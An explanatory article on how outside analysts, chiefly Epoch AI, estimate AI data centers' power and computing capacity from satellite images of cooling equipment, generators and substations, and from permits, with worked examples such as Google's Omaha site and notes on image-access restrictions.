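# Estimating data-center computing capacity from satellite imagery and power infrastructure

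## What is being measured, and why from the outside?

An AI data center is one or more neighboring buildings filled with specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence systems. The companies behind the largest ones seldom publish how many chips a site holds or how much electricity it draws, so outside analysts estimate both from satellite images of the buildings and cooling equipment, from substations and generators, and from available permits and filings. The best documented collection of such estimates is the public database of Epoch AI, a research group that studies the growth of AI. In early December 2026, the database covered 96 sites that together could draw up to 19.6 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, compared with New York City's peak demand of about 11 GW.

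### From the grid to the chips, and out again as heat

A large site normally takes its electricity from the grid, through a substation that lowers the high voltage of the power lines to a level the site can use. Some sites also burn natural gas in their own turbines, at least until the grid connection can carry the full load. Batteries and rows of diesel generators provide backup power during outages. Inside, the current goes to racks, cabinets a little over 2 meters tall that hold the servers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the example of Nvidia's NVL72 rack, which holds 72 AI chips and draws over 100 kilowatts (kW), about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center.

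The AI chips use less than half of the power a site draws. Epoch AI calculates that a site built around Nvidia's GB200 systems must supply 2.44 watts at full load for every watt its AI chips consume. The rest goes to other parts of the servers, networking, cooling and losses in power conversion.

Nearly all the electricity that IT equipment consumes ends up as heat, according to Umland, Goetzler and colleagues in *Can an AI Chatbot Help Heat Your House?*, a paper on reusing waste heat, and almost all of that heat leaves the building. In a modern AI data center, a liquid coolant runs through metal plates mounted on the chips, picks up the heat and passes it to a loop of water, which carries it out of the computer halls. Air-cooled chillers or cooling towers then release it outdoors. An air-cooled chiller is a box-shaped refrigeration unit that blows the heat into the air with many small fans.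 A cooling tower has a few large fans and removes heat by evaporating water.

Fans and air conditioning can often cool an ordinary data center, but not racks that draw 100 kW each. The equipment that releases heat from those racks usually has to stand outside, on the roof or along the walls. Racks are also getting denser. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025.

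### The quantities

Analysts describe a site using two measures of power, the ratio between them, and a measure of computing. The examples below come from Epoch AI's record for Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that serves OpenAI, as of March 24, 2026, when two buildings were running.

| Quantity | Meaning | Abilene, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | Electrical power, in megawatts (MW), that the site can supply to its servers and networking equipment | 206 MW |
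| Facility power | IT power plus the power for cooling, conversion losses and lighting | 288 MW |
| Peak PUE (peak power usage effectiveness) | Facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity | 288 ÷ 206 = 1.4 |
| H100-equivalent (H100e) | Computing capacity, as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak 8-bit performance | 254,674 H100e |

PUE is normally an average, calculated by dividing the energy a facility consumes over some period by the energy its IT equipment consumes. Peak PUE compares capacities and is slightly higher, because the cooling must handle the hottest days. Google's data centers averaged a PUE of 1.09 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for Google and the other largest cloud companies, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is better evidence for a particular site. The 1.4 averages two published figures, 1.44 from the Uptime Institute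 and 1.35 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The Uptime Institute's figure looks like an average PUE, so by Epoch AI's own reasoning 1.4 may be slightly low.

A "1 GW data center" can therefore mean a site with 1 GW of facility power or one with 1 GW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, a site with 1 GW of facility power has about 714 MW for its computers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the post that launched the database, counted gigawatts of facility power, but the database now ranks sites by IT power.

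Sites hold different chips, so their capacity is converted to H100-equivalents (H100e) for comparison. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put Nvidia's newer B200 at about 2.5 H100e and Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.76, so 1,000 of the Huawei chips count as about 760 H100e. The unit is based on theoretical peak speeds from manufacturers' data sheets and doesn't measure how much useful work the chips do.

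### Capacity, load and use

Every figure in the table is a capacity, the power a site could support with its equipment running at full power. Load is the power a site draws at a given moment, which is usually lower. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, which would mean roughly 12 to 16 GW for the 96 sites together. The two are easy to confuse. Epoch AI's own overview describes the largest site by IT power, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, as "drawing" 1,037 MW, but that figure is its IT capacity.

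At a site that is still filling up, the gap can be much wider. In June 2026 SynMax, a satellite-analysis company that serves energy markets, examined the generator yard of a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, partly using thermal images. It estimated that generators with 35 to 50 MW of output were running, out of 90 to 125 MW installed. Counting only the installed generators would have overstated the load by a factor of two or more.

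Use, meaning who runs what on the chips, is the hardest thing to determine from outside. At Abilene, Crusoe developed the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI names a user for 71 of its 96 sites and marks each name as confident, likely or speculative. The contracts between AI companies and the owners of the chips are often secret. A photograph of the roof also doesn't directly show whether the chips below are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

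### Why power

Analysts estimating computing capacity would rather count chips, but the chips are indoors. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, researchers sceptical of the approach, argued in late 2024 that the number, type and power consumption of chips are all difficult to extract from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports their view and acknowledges that no image can show the chips. It supports a more modest use of the images, to check visible construction and make broad estimates of capacity.

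Analysts can estimate a data center's computing capacity from outside by looking at its power and cooling infrastructure. Chips need power and produce heat that must be removed, so the installed cooling limits how many chips a company can run. Most of that cooling equipment stands where a satellite can photograph it. Substations, generators and permits provide separate estimates of roughly the same quantity, so an analyst can check one against another. The visible evidence can be incomplete, however. For example, Amazon's standard data center design has no obvious fans outside, yet according to Epoch AI, such a building can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips.

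Power is also only a rough guide to computing. New Carlisle has 1,037 MW of IT power and an estimated 818,000 H100e. SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Memphis, has less power (946 MW) but more computing capacity (1,112,000 H100e). It gets about 50% more computing per megawatt because it runs mainly on Nvidia chips, while Amazon installs its own Trainium chips at New Carlisle. An analyst who estimates the power correctly but guesses the wrong chips can therefore still be far off on computing capacity.

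### The chain of inference

A full estimate takes five steps: find the site, measure its equipment, estimate its power, infer its chips, and judge whether it is running. Cottier and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, took all five for a Huawei campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Huawei's documents describe servers there built for large AI models, which suggested that much of the campus was for AI. High-resolution images showed nearly identical three-story buildings in three zones. Cottier and Bye judged the north zone unlikely to hold powerful AI chips because its buildings had few cooling towers, so they concentrated on four densely cooled buildings in the other two zones.

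Epoch AI's model of cooling equipment gave 286 MW of IT power for the four buildings, based on the type, size and number of their cooling units. Cottier and Bye then inferred which chips the buildings held from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip goes into service four months after its sale. They also checked for signs that the buildings were running. One image appeared to show water vapor above a cooling tower, and another had colored "ghosts" on several fans, which appear when the blades move while the satellite is taking the picture. They judged three of the four buildings to be running, with about 113,000 Huawei chips between them, or 81,000 H100e.

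The 90% confidence interval on that last number runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, a nearly fourfold range. Errors carry forward into later steps, so if the analyst misidentifies the type of cooling unit, the power estimate is wrong and so is everything calculated from it.

### What an image can show

The resolution of a satellite image is the length of ground that one side of a pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites frequently supply free images at 10-meter resolution. Commercial suppliers such as Airbus and Vantor sell images with resolutions down to about 30 centimeters, fine enough that more than a thousand pixels would fit inside one Sentinel-2 pixel.

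A cooling-tower fan at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, is 5.5 meters across. It spans about 18 pixels in a 30 cm image, so an analyst can count and measure the fans there. In a Sentinel-2 image, the same fan covers about a quarter of one pixel, and an analyst can't distinguish it from its surroundings. The fans on air-cooled chillers are smaller, and analysts need images of about 30 cm or finer to count them. The Federation of American Scientists report gives 50 cm as the threshold for recognizing a site's main features, such as generators and substations.

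Sentinel-2 images show changes on the scale of a whole site, clearly enough to date when land was cleared and roofs appeared. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where the company Khazna was building a data center, an image from October 14, 2024 showed a dark line inside the new perimeter. This supported Khazna's announcement the next day that it had broken ground, but identifying the line as the beginning of a paved road required a sharper image from the following month.

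Sharp images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and recent ones can cost thousands of dollars each. Clouds hide the ground from both kinds of satellite.

### Who makes the estimates, and for whom

The United States has the most large AI data centers but no standard, mandatory report of what each one consumes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026) urges Congress to create one that separates IT equipment from cooling and training from everyday use. There is no public list of planned sites either. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes developers working through obscure holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC, for as long as they can.

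Epoch AI opened its database, intended for the public, researchers, policymakers and investors, on November 4, 2025 with 13 American sites. The database has since grown to 96 sites, still mostly American. Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%, so the share outside the database is quite uncertain.

SemiAnalysis sells its model to technology companies, energy and industrial firms and Wall Street investors, who mostly want to know whether a site will open on time. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that a widely repeated claim about delays counted speculative announcements as real projects. Their own forecast for the data centers that the largest cloud companies build for themselves had moved by only about 1% in six months.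 This stability does not show that the forecast is accurate, and they are defending a product whose full data only paying customers can inspect. But their examples of announced sites where nothing had been built are a good reason not to rely on press releases.

SynMax has also checked company schedules against images. A 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, meant for Oracle and OpenAI, is due in the second half of 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that SynMax found the site had only six cleared plots in early April, with construction visible on one. The companies involved in this and similar projects denied that they were late.

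Cleanview concentrates on sites that generate their own electricity. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas used permits, filings and Airbus images to follow 59 American data centers with plans for about 90 GW of on-site power, and found that only about 2 GW was operating by mid-2026. Academic research also uses capacity figures to study emissions. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), for example, estimates missing power capacities from floor area and local climate.

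The Federation of American Scientists report is meant for governments and local communities. It recommends using satellite images to check whether companies comply with their permits, to follow construction in less transparent countries such as China and Saudi Arabia, and eventually to verify international agreements on AI. Its author had previously worked on Epoch AI's database, so its favorable view of Epoch AI's methods is not an independent test of them.

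## How are data centers found in satellite images?

Analysts usually begin with a company announcement, news story, social media post or industry database that names a data center's city or county. They then use satellite images to narrow the search to a set of buildings.

### From a lead to a confirmed site

Epoch AI found Stargate Abilene in its older database of GPU clusters (groups of linked AI chips), and learned of Crusoe's Goodnight site from the data provider Aterio and of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times. Other leads can come from public directories, including Google's list of its own data centers, Data Center Map, Baxtel and an atlas from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. These directories vary in completeness and accuracy, according to the Federation of American Scientists report.

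The search in Madison County, Mississippi, shows the usual sequence. The Epoch AI team had read that some of Amazon's data centers were there. Buying sharp images of the whole county would have been wasteful, because 1,000 square kilometers would cost at least $15,000, at $15 per square kilometer, and most of the images would show fields and woods. The team instead looked over a large part of the county in Google Earth, which is free, and noticed a big patch of freshly cleared land. They zoomed in and found buildings that could be data centers. They then compared a sharp image of those buildings with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. The buildings matched, so the team added the site to its list as a new Amazon data center.

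Comparing a building with a company's known data centers works because large companies reuse their designs. This is especially useful for Amazon, whose standard building has no obvious fans outside, so an analyst searching for cooling equipment could easily miss it. But the method requires a known example from the same company, so it doesn't work for a company's first site or its first site of a new design.

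The early search uses both Google Earth and Sentinel-2 images. Google Earth's are much sharper, but the user can't choose when they were taken, and the latest one may predate the construction. Sentinel-2's are coarse but frequent and recent, so they will show a new clearing where Google Earth still shows farmland. If the site doesn't appear in either, Epoch AI returns to text sources and uses AI tools to look for a more precise address, often in a permit.

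A search for one site sometimes leads to others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the Epoch AI team came across Amazon and Microsoft sites it had not known about, though data centers were already likely in that small area. The Federation of American Scientists report says it is doubtful that analysts can find large data centers from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic, and describes automated detection as mostly conceptual so far. The Madison County and New Albany searches show that people can find data centers by eye once they have narrowed the search to a county or a business park, which is much easier than searching a country.

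### Telling a data center from a warehouse

The main hall of a large data center is a big building with a flat or gently sloping roof, often white or pale. Many warehouses look the same. The Federation of American Scientists report suggests checking the building's edges, since a building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Epoch AI distinguishes modern AI data centers from warehouses and factories by looking for a combination of three features.

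| Feature | How it looks from above | What it can be confused with |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling units | Rectangular units around the building or on its roof, with fans on top that sometimes look like dark holes | Backup generators, which also stand in rows but have no visible fans |
| Backup generators | Narrow, pale boxes at regular intervals along the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks | Cooling units, shipping containers, or gas turbines, which are larger and have cylindrical stacks |
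| Substation | In the United States, an open gray slab with transformers (large boxes), steel frames and cables | A switchyard, which reroutes power without changing its voltage, or a substation that serves a neighbor |

Substations, cooling units and backup generators indicate a data center more reliably together than separately, because factories also have substations and cooling units, and hospitals have backup generators. Image sharpness also matters, because cooling units and generators both look like rows of pale boxes when the fans are too small to see.

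Of the three, substations vary the most from country to country. In China they are often inside a rectangular building, recognizable mainly by the cables coming out of it. In hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, operators may put them indoors to control the temperature. The local utility's power station next to Khazna's Ajman site is a white-roofed rectangular building, which an analyst used to American sites could mistake for a warehouse. Even an obvious substation may not supply the data center beside it, and an image can't show whether it does when the cables run underground.

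All three features also appear late in construction. According to the Federation of American Scientists report, builders clear the site, lay foundations, put up the steel frame, add the roof and outer walls, and only then install cooling equipment and substations. At Ajman in May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, the only signs of development were some temporary white storage units and two fenced construction yards, none of which indicated a data center. Analysts can see construction long before they can tell from images alone what is being built, so early identifications depend heavily on permits, announcements and resemblance to known sites.

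### How much of the world's AI computing is on the map?

In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the first 13 sites it covered held 15% of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the share at 44% across 86 sites by September 16, 2026. On December 3, the estimate was 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

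The average site's share of the world total has fallen from a little over 1% for the first 13 sites to about half a percent for the 99 in the latest count. This is what one would expect if the team found most of the largest sites early, and it means that each further percentage point of coverage will take more work.

Nobody has a complete list of AI data centers, so the missing share can't be measured directly. Epoch AI instead divides the estimated capacity of the chips at its sites by the capacity of all AI chips in use worldwide, which it estimates from its database of chip sales. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* describes the first version of that database, published on January 8, 2026. It covered chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei and gave a world total of more than 15 million H100e. The original 15% would have been a little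 over 2 million H100e of that total.

The numerator and denominator are both uncertain, which probably explains the wide interval. Chip makers often don't publish exact sales, so the world total relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder. Chips also take time to install, and Epoch AI generally assumes one quarter between sale and use. The estimated capacity at each site depends on measurements of cooling equipment and, in most cases, on an educated guess about which chips are inside. Independent errors at individual sites would largely cancel out, so the wide interval suggests either errors that affect many sites at once, such as a wrong assumption about a company's chips, or a large error in the world total.

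Between 21% and 70% of the world's AI computing could therefore be outside the database. The rise from 44% to 46% is much smaller than that uncertainty. The database's coverage has certainly grown since November 2025, given how many sites the team has added, but the exact increase is less clear because the first figure was a share of the chips that manufacturers had *delivered*, and the latest is a share of the chips *deployed*.

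### What the search misses

Epoch AI mostly limits its database to data centers that began operating in 2024 or later, so it leaves out many AI chips in older buildings, even when the buildings' addresses are publicly known. It also gives priority to the sites with the most computing capacity.

Epoch AI emphasizes that its database misses many data centers under 100 MW, which it says could add up to a significant amount of computing. The database includes a few small sites, and Epoch AI gives its range as under 50 MW to over 1,000 MW. Twenty 50 MW sites would have about as much IT power as Amazon's New Carlisle campus but would take far more effort to find. Small sites get less news coverage and need less cleared land. Some are in existing buildings in cities or industrial areas, where the three features may not be visible at all.

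Starting from text also favors companies that announce their projects and places where officials publish permits, which helps explain why the database is still mostly American. To balance this, Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States. This is sensible, but it makes site counts hard to compare between countries. The database works best as an inventory of large, recent data centers. Its totals for a company or country are closer to a minimum than to a fair sample, and a low total may only reflect a less thorough search.

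### Limits on the images

Archived images are easier to get than new ones, so most of the images that outside analysts use are at least somewhat out of date. Epoch AI buys archived images and pays for satellites to take new ones, mostly through the marketplace SkyWatch.

Satellites usually pass overhead often enough to follow a data center's construction. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* reports that Planet Labs has about 200 satellites, which together can photograph much of the Earth every day. Vantor's 10 satellites take much sharper images and can return to a high-priority location 15 times a day. A data center typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so one clear image every few weeks is enough. In rainy regions, clouds can make even that difficult to get.

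Access to images is a less predictable limit. According to Scientific American, private satellite companies have no obligation to release their images promptly. Governments can also press them not to. In March 2025, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images provided through a US government service. The restrictions in 2026 were much broader.

After the US and Israeli attack on Iran on February 28, Planet delayed its high-resolution images of the region by 96 hours. It then extended the delay to 14 days for all of Iran, nearby allied bases, the Gulf states and existing conflict zones, according to Al-Monitor's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026). On April 4, Planet told customers that it would withhold images of the conflict region indefinitely, going back to March 9, because the US government had asked all providers to do so, according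 to Shakil's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026). Vantor told Shakil that the government had not contacted it, but it was already limiting who could order new images or buy existing ones for parts of the Middle East.

Those two policies affect data-center tracking differently. Planet kept taking pictures, and in early July it restored access to about 250,000 images taken since March 9, as Кенер (2026) reported in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*. An analyst could therefore reconstruct four months of building work. But if a restriction stops a customer from ordering a new image, there may be no picture to recover later. The Gulf states include the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna planned to finish the first phase of its Ajman data center in December 2026.

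Al Arabiya's *EU grants US request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) reported that the European Union had also agreed to delay free Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images over the Gulf by 24 hours. On July 29, the Council of the European Union declared the publication of that decision null and void in *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026), but did not say whether the delay had ended. A 24-hour delay makes practically no difference to someone following a construction project. The precedent of restricting free images matters more, because analysts use Sentinel-2 when commercial images are unavailable.

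*The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how, during the war, the Washington Post documented damage at 15 US military sites using 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media. The newspaper checked 109 of the images against Sentinel-2 imagery. The same kind of check could confirm that a data center has a new roof, but not how many fans it has.

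The restrictions also reached beyond the Middle East. In October 2026, Apollo Mapping's *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* told customers that the company had been unable to deliver high-resolution images of some zones during the previous six months, including places in Europe and North America. Apollo Mapping is a reseller that has supplied Airbus images for Epoch AI's database. Apollo Mapping said the zones had recently shrunk a good deal, but it did not list them, so outsiders can't tell whether any contained data centers.

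US officials may want more control over the commercial satellite imaging industry. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), relaying a New York Times report, reported on December 2 that companies were still limiting access to images of the Middle East. The House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry. Kevin O'Connell, whom NEWSru.co.il identifies as head of the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily provide images of the same areas.

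## How do buildings and cooling equipment reveal power capacity?

Analysts can estimate a data center's power capacity from the size of its buildings or from its cooling equipment. Floor area is easier to measure, because free maps show the outlines of most large buildings. Measuring cooling equipment takes sharper images and more expertise, but the equipment corresponds much more closely to the heat the chips give off, and so to the electricity they use.

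### Floor area

In *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2024) estimated the emissions of 2,132 American data centers. They needed each site's power capacity, so they estimated the 337 missing figures with a statistical model trained on the other 1,795 sites. The model used a site's floor area, its climate, the organization that balances its regional grid, and whether it was "hyperscale", the largest type. The researchers got many of the floor areas by matching addresses to building outlines in OpenStreetMap, a free online map.

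The model had an R-squared of 0.77, meaning it explained 77% of the variation between sites. A score of 1 would be a perfect prediction, and 0 would be no better than guessing the average every time. Its estimates depended mainly on floor area, which had an importance score of 0.76 out of 1, compared with 0.11 for hyperscale status. On average, the estimates were too low.

*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, by much of the same team, presents a successor model covering only 403 hyperscale sites. The sites averaged about 40 MW of facility power and about 1,600 watts per square meter of floor. The new model's accuracy depended heavily on which sites the researchers held back to test it.

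| Sites held back for testing | R-squared | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| One random 15% of sites | 0.81 | 8.1 MW |
| A random 15%, repeated many times | 0.49 | 10.4 MW |
| All sites in one type of climate | 0.28 | 13.5 MW |

The first result was evidently high by chance. The researchers treat the last result as the best guide to how the model would perform in unfamiliar regions, and they used the model only to fill in six missing capacities. The older model's 0.77 also came from a single split of the data, so it may be too high as well. It also had an easier task, because its sites ranged from 0.04 MW to 325 MW. Floor area can easily separate a server room from a campus, but it is much less useful for ranking large data centers of roughly the same size.

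The middle half of the hyperscale sites had power densities of 1.1 to 2.1 kilowatts per square meter, so two buildings with the same floor area could easily differ by a factor of two in power. Even the capacities used for training came from a directory, Baxtel, rather than from meter readings. Baxtel gathers them from news reports, satellite images and the companies themselves.

### Why floor area misleads for AI

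AI data centers can fall well outside that range because their racks can draw ten times as much power as ordinary ones. The difference per square meter of building is usually smaller, since higher-power racks need more room for electrical and cooling equipment, but it is still large enough to make estimates based on averages unreliable.

Cleanview lists the first building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, at 303,126 square feet (about 28,000 square meters) and 87 MW. At the hyperscale average of 151 watts per square foot, a building of that size would have 46 MW, a little over half the listed capacity, even though the average includes Google buildings.

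Floor area can also be hard to measure. A satellite image shows a building's footprint, but a three-story building has about three times that much floor. Free maps also lag behind construction, so they can miss new buildings, which matter most for AI. The hyperscale researchers could establish a floor area for only 403 of their initial 675 sites, partly because some of the buildings were too new to appear in the maps and images they used.

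### Cooling equipment from above

Analysts work from the equipment that releases heat outdoors, which comes in four main types.

| Equipment | How it works | How it looks from above |
|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | Refrigerates the data center's water and blows the heat into the air | A long box with a grid of small fans |
| Cooling tower | Cools a separate loop of water, which carries heat from chillers, by evaporating some of it | Rectangular or square clusters with large round fan openings |
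| Dry cooler | Passes warm liquid through tubes while fans blow outside air across them, without refrigeration or evaporation | Rows of fans, much like an air-cooled chiller |
| Air-cooled condenser | Receives hot refrigerant gas from compressors elsewhere and cools it until it turns back into a liquid | Fans above or beside coils, also easy to mistake for other equipment |

The chillers that work with cooling towers are usually indoors, according to the Federation of American Scientists report, so an analyst may see the towers but not the chillers. Air-cooled chillers sit entirely outside. At Stargate Abilene, for example, a row of units with 24 fans each stands beside the buildings.

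A fan on a cooling tower can remove far more heat than a fan on a chiller because the tower's fan is much larger and evaporating water absorbs a great deal of heat. An analyst therefore has to identify the type of equipment before counting fans.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI built its cooling model from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, which list each unit's physical features and how much heat it can remove. It then used regression to fit equations that predict heat capacity from features visible from above, mainly the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. For air-cooled chillers, the number of fans alone gives an estimate. Cooling towers have a separate equation.

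Counting fans works for chillers because manufacturers tend to make a bigger chiller by adding more sections of coil, each with its own fans. For cooling towers, fan diameter matters more. If a tower's capacity is proportional to the area of its fan, measuring a 5.5-meter fan one pixel too wide in an image with 30 cm pixels adds about 11% to the estimate. The units at a site are usually identical, so the same error would affect all of them and wouldn't average out.

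Epoch AI then uses two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the IT equipment, such as power supplies and lights. The cooling system must remove somewhat more heat than the computers produce, but it doesn't have to remove more than the whole facility produces, so the overhead should be between 1 and the peak PUE.

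SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems* gives the rule of thumb that cooling typically uses 60–80% of the electricity that doesn't go to IT equipment. The other 20–40% goes to electrical losses, lighting and offices. At a PUE of 1.4, a data center uses 0.4 watts on everything else for every watt of IT power. Losses, lighting and offices would account for 0.08 to 0.16 watts of that, which end up as heat in the building. The cooling system would therefore have to remove roughly 1.1 watts of heat per watt of IT power, a cooling overhead of 1.1. The overhead would be higher for cooling towers, which also have to remove the heat from the chillers' compressors.

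Suppose an analyst counts 55 air-cooled chillers, and the regression gives 2 MW of cooling for each. Together they can remove 110 MW of heat. Dividing by an overhead of 1.1 gives 100 MW of IT power, and multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 140 MW of facility power. An overhead of 1.16 instead of 1.1 would lower the IT estimate by only about 5%. A peak PUE of 1.2 instead of 1.4 would cut facility power by 14% but leave IT power unchanged. The capacity per unit is the most uncertain number in the calculation, and any error in it changes both results by the same percentage.

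### The Omaha example

On its methodology page, Epoch AI illustrates the model with a building at Google's Omaha site that has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans. The model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which Epoch AI says almost exactly matches the figure in a state permit document.

The document is a draft from the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy (NDEE), *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025). Google's name isn't on it, but the applicant is Westwood Solutions LLC, which Gonzalez (2023) reported in *Google Seeks To Stretch Farther In Northwest Omaha* represents Google at the site. Cooling towers appear in an air-quality permit because they release fine droplets containing dissolved minerals, which count as particle pollution. Air-cooled chillers don't release such droplets, so an analyst is less likely to find this kind of check for them.

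The fact sheet gives the towers' maximum water flow, 144,480 gallons per minute, but no heat capacity. Epoch AI converts one to the other with an industry rule that 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts of heat:

144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W = about 212 MW

That is within 1% of the model's 210.5 MW, but the fact sheet's total covers two buildings. It lists 14 towers for Buildings 1 and 2. Each tower has two cells (sections with their own fans), and 5,160 gallons of water per minute flow through each cell. The seven towers of one building would therefore handle 72,240 gallons per minute, or about 106 MW of heat.

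The model's 210.5 MW probably also covers both buildings, in which case the match is as close as Epoch AI describes and the page counted only half the towers. If the figure covers only the seven towers in the picture, the model overestimated their capacity by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the database page for the site, puts each building at 79 MW of IT power, whereas the formula would have given at least 175 MW with 210.5 MW of cooling per building and an overhead of no more than 1.2.

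Even with the corrected figure, dividing 106 MW of cooling by 79 MW of IT power gives 1.34, well above the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for Google. At that PUE, each building would draw about 95 MW in total and couldn't give off more heat than that, so the towers appear to have at least 11 MW of spare cooling capacity.

The database page gives no reason for the difference, but a spare tower may well explain it. If one of the seven towers is a spare for breakdowns and maintenance, the other six can remove about 91 MW. That would be 1.15 times the IT power, a reasonable overhead.

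The flow conversion could also be responsible. The rule of 3 gallons per minute per ton assumes the tower cools the water by 10°F (5.6°C). If the water at Omaha cools by only 8°F, the same flow carries away 85 MW per building instead of 106 MW. So the permit is a good check on the number of towers and their flow, but a weaker check on the heat they remove.

Phased installation can't explain the gap, because both buildings are complete. On July 29, 2024, however, Building 2 had only three of its seven towers, and a capacity estimate based on that count would have been less than half the eventual figure. Epoch AI avoids this error by adding a building's power only when it judges the building to be operational. It added Building 2 in November 2024, after the towers were finished.

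The different estimates for Building 1 compare as follows:

| Basis | Estimate for Building 1 |
|---|---|
| Floor area at the hyperscale average | 46 MW of facility power |
| Water flow in the permit | 106 MW of cooling |
| Epoch AI's database | 79 MW of IT power, or about 95 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2 |
| Cleanview's listing | 87 MW, without saying which kind of power |

Cleanview's figure falls between Epoch AI's two figures, so the listings agree fairly well whichever kind of power Cleanview means. They may not be independent, since both could be based on the same permits.

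Epoch AI assumes that Buildings 3, 4 and 5 will also have 79 MW of IT power each, but this is less certain. In May 2026, it noted that the towers at Building 3 were unusually spaced. In July, the state proposed to allow 24 more two-cell towers at the site, according to the notice in the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Westwood Solutions LLC*. The notice doesn't specify the towers' size or which buildings they are for. But 24 is not a multiple of seven, so at least one future building may have a different layout from the first two.

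### Operating conditions and climate

A cooling unit's capacity to remove heat depends on its operating point, meaning conditions such as the temperature of the outside air and of the water it has to supply. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that, under different conditions, a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, though Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

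The required water temperature is particularly hard to judge from outside. In their simulations of liquid-cooled data centers, researchers at NC State University choose the cooling equipment partly by how warm the water to the racks can be. Their options include chillers with cooling towers, dry coolers, and economizers that can provide some or all of the cooling in place of the chillers in suitable weather. A chiller can usually remove more heat when the water it supplies can be warmer. If an AI data center runs on warm water and the model uses ratings for colder water, the estimate will be too low.

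Air-cooled equipment removes less heat when the outside air is 40°C than when it is 25°C, so a site in a desert needs more chillers than a site in a cool climate to support the same computers. An analyst who assumes the same cooling capacity per fan at both sites will overestimate the desert site's capacity. Evaporative cooling is less effective in humid air because water evaporates more slowly.

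Climate and cooling type also affect how much facility power a given IT load requires. Air cooling is less efficient than evaporative cooling, so it tends to have a higher peak PUE. Epoch AI chooses its default of 1.2 or 1.4 by company, so it has to adjust the value when there is evidence that a site's cooling is unusual.

### Spare units

Data centers need to stay cool when a chiller fails, so companies often install more units than they need. Power Atlas' *Data Center Tiers*, an anonymous online reference, gives the common arrangements for a site that needs four chillers:

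| Arrangement | Chillers installed | Installed capacity compared with need |
|---|---|---|
| One spare | 5 | 1.25 times |
| Two spares | 6 | 1.5 times |
| A complete second set | 8 | 2 times |
| Two sets, each with its own spare | 10 | 2.5 times |

Spare cooling units look the same as the others from above. Epoch AI's formula has no term for spares, so an analyst who counts every unit and uses an ordinary overhead will overestimate IT power by 25% if one unit in five is a spare, and by 100% if there is a complete second set. Large sites can share a few spares among many units, which makes the smaller errors more likely, though a cautious owner could install a full second set.

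Spares are only one source of excess capacity. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* notes that companies routinely size a site's electrical infrastructure for the worst cooling conditions, then add a safety margin and room for more computers. They presumably oversize cooling equipment for similar reasons, so installed cooling is a better guide to the most computing a building could support than to what is inside it now.

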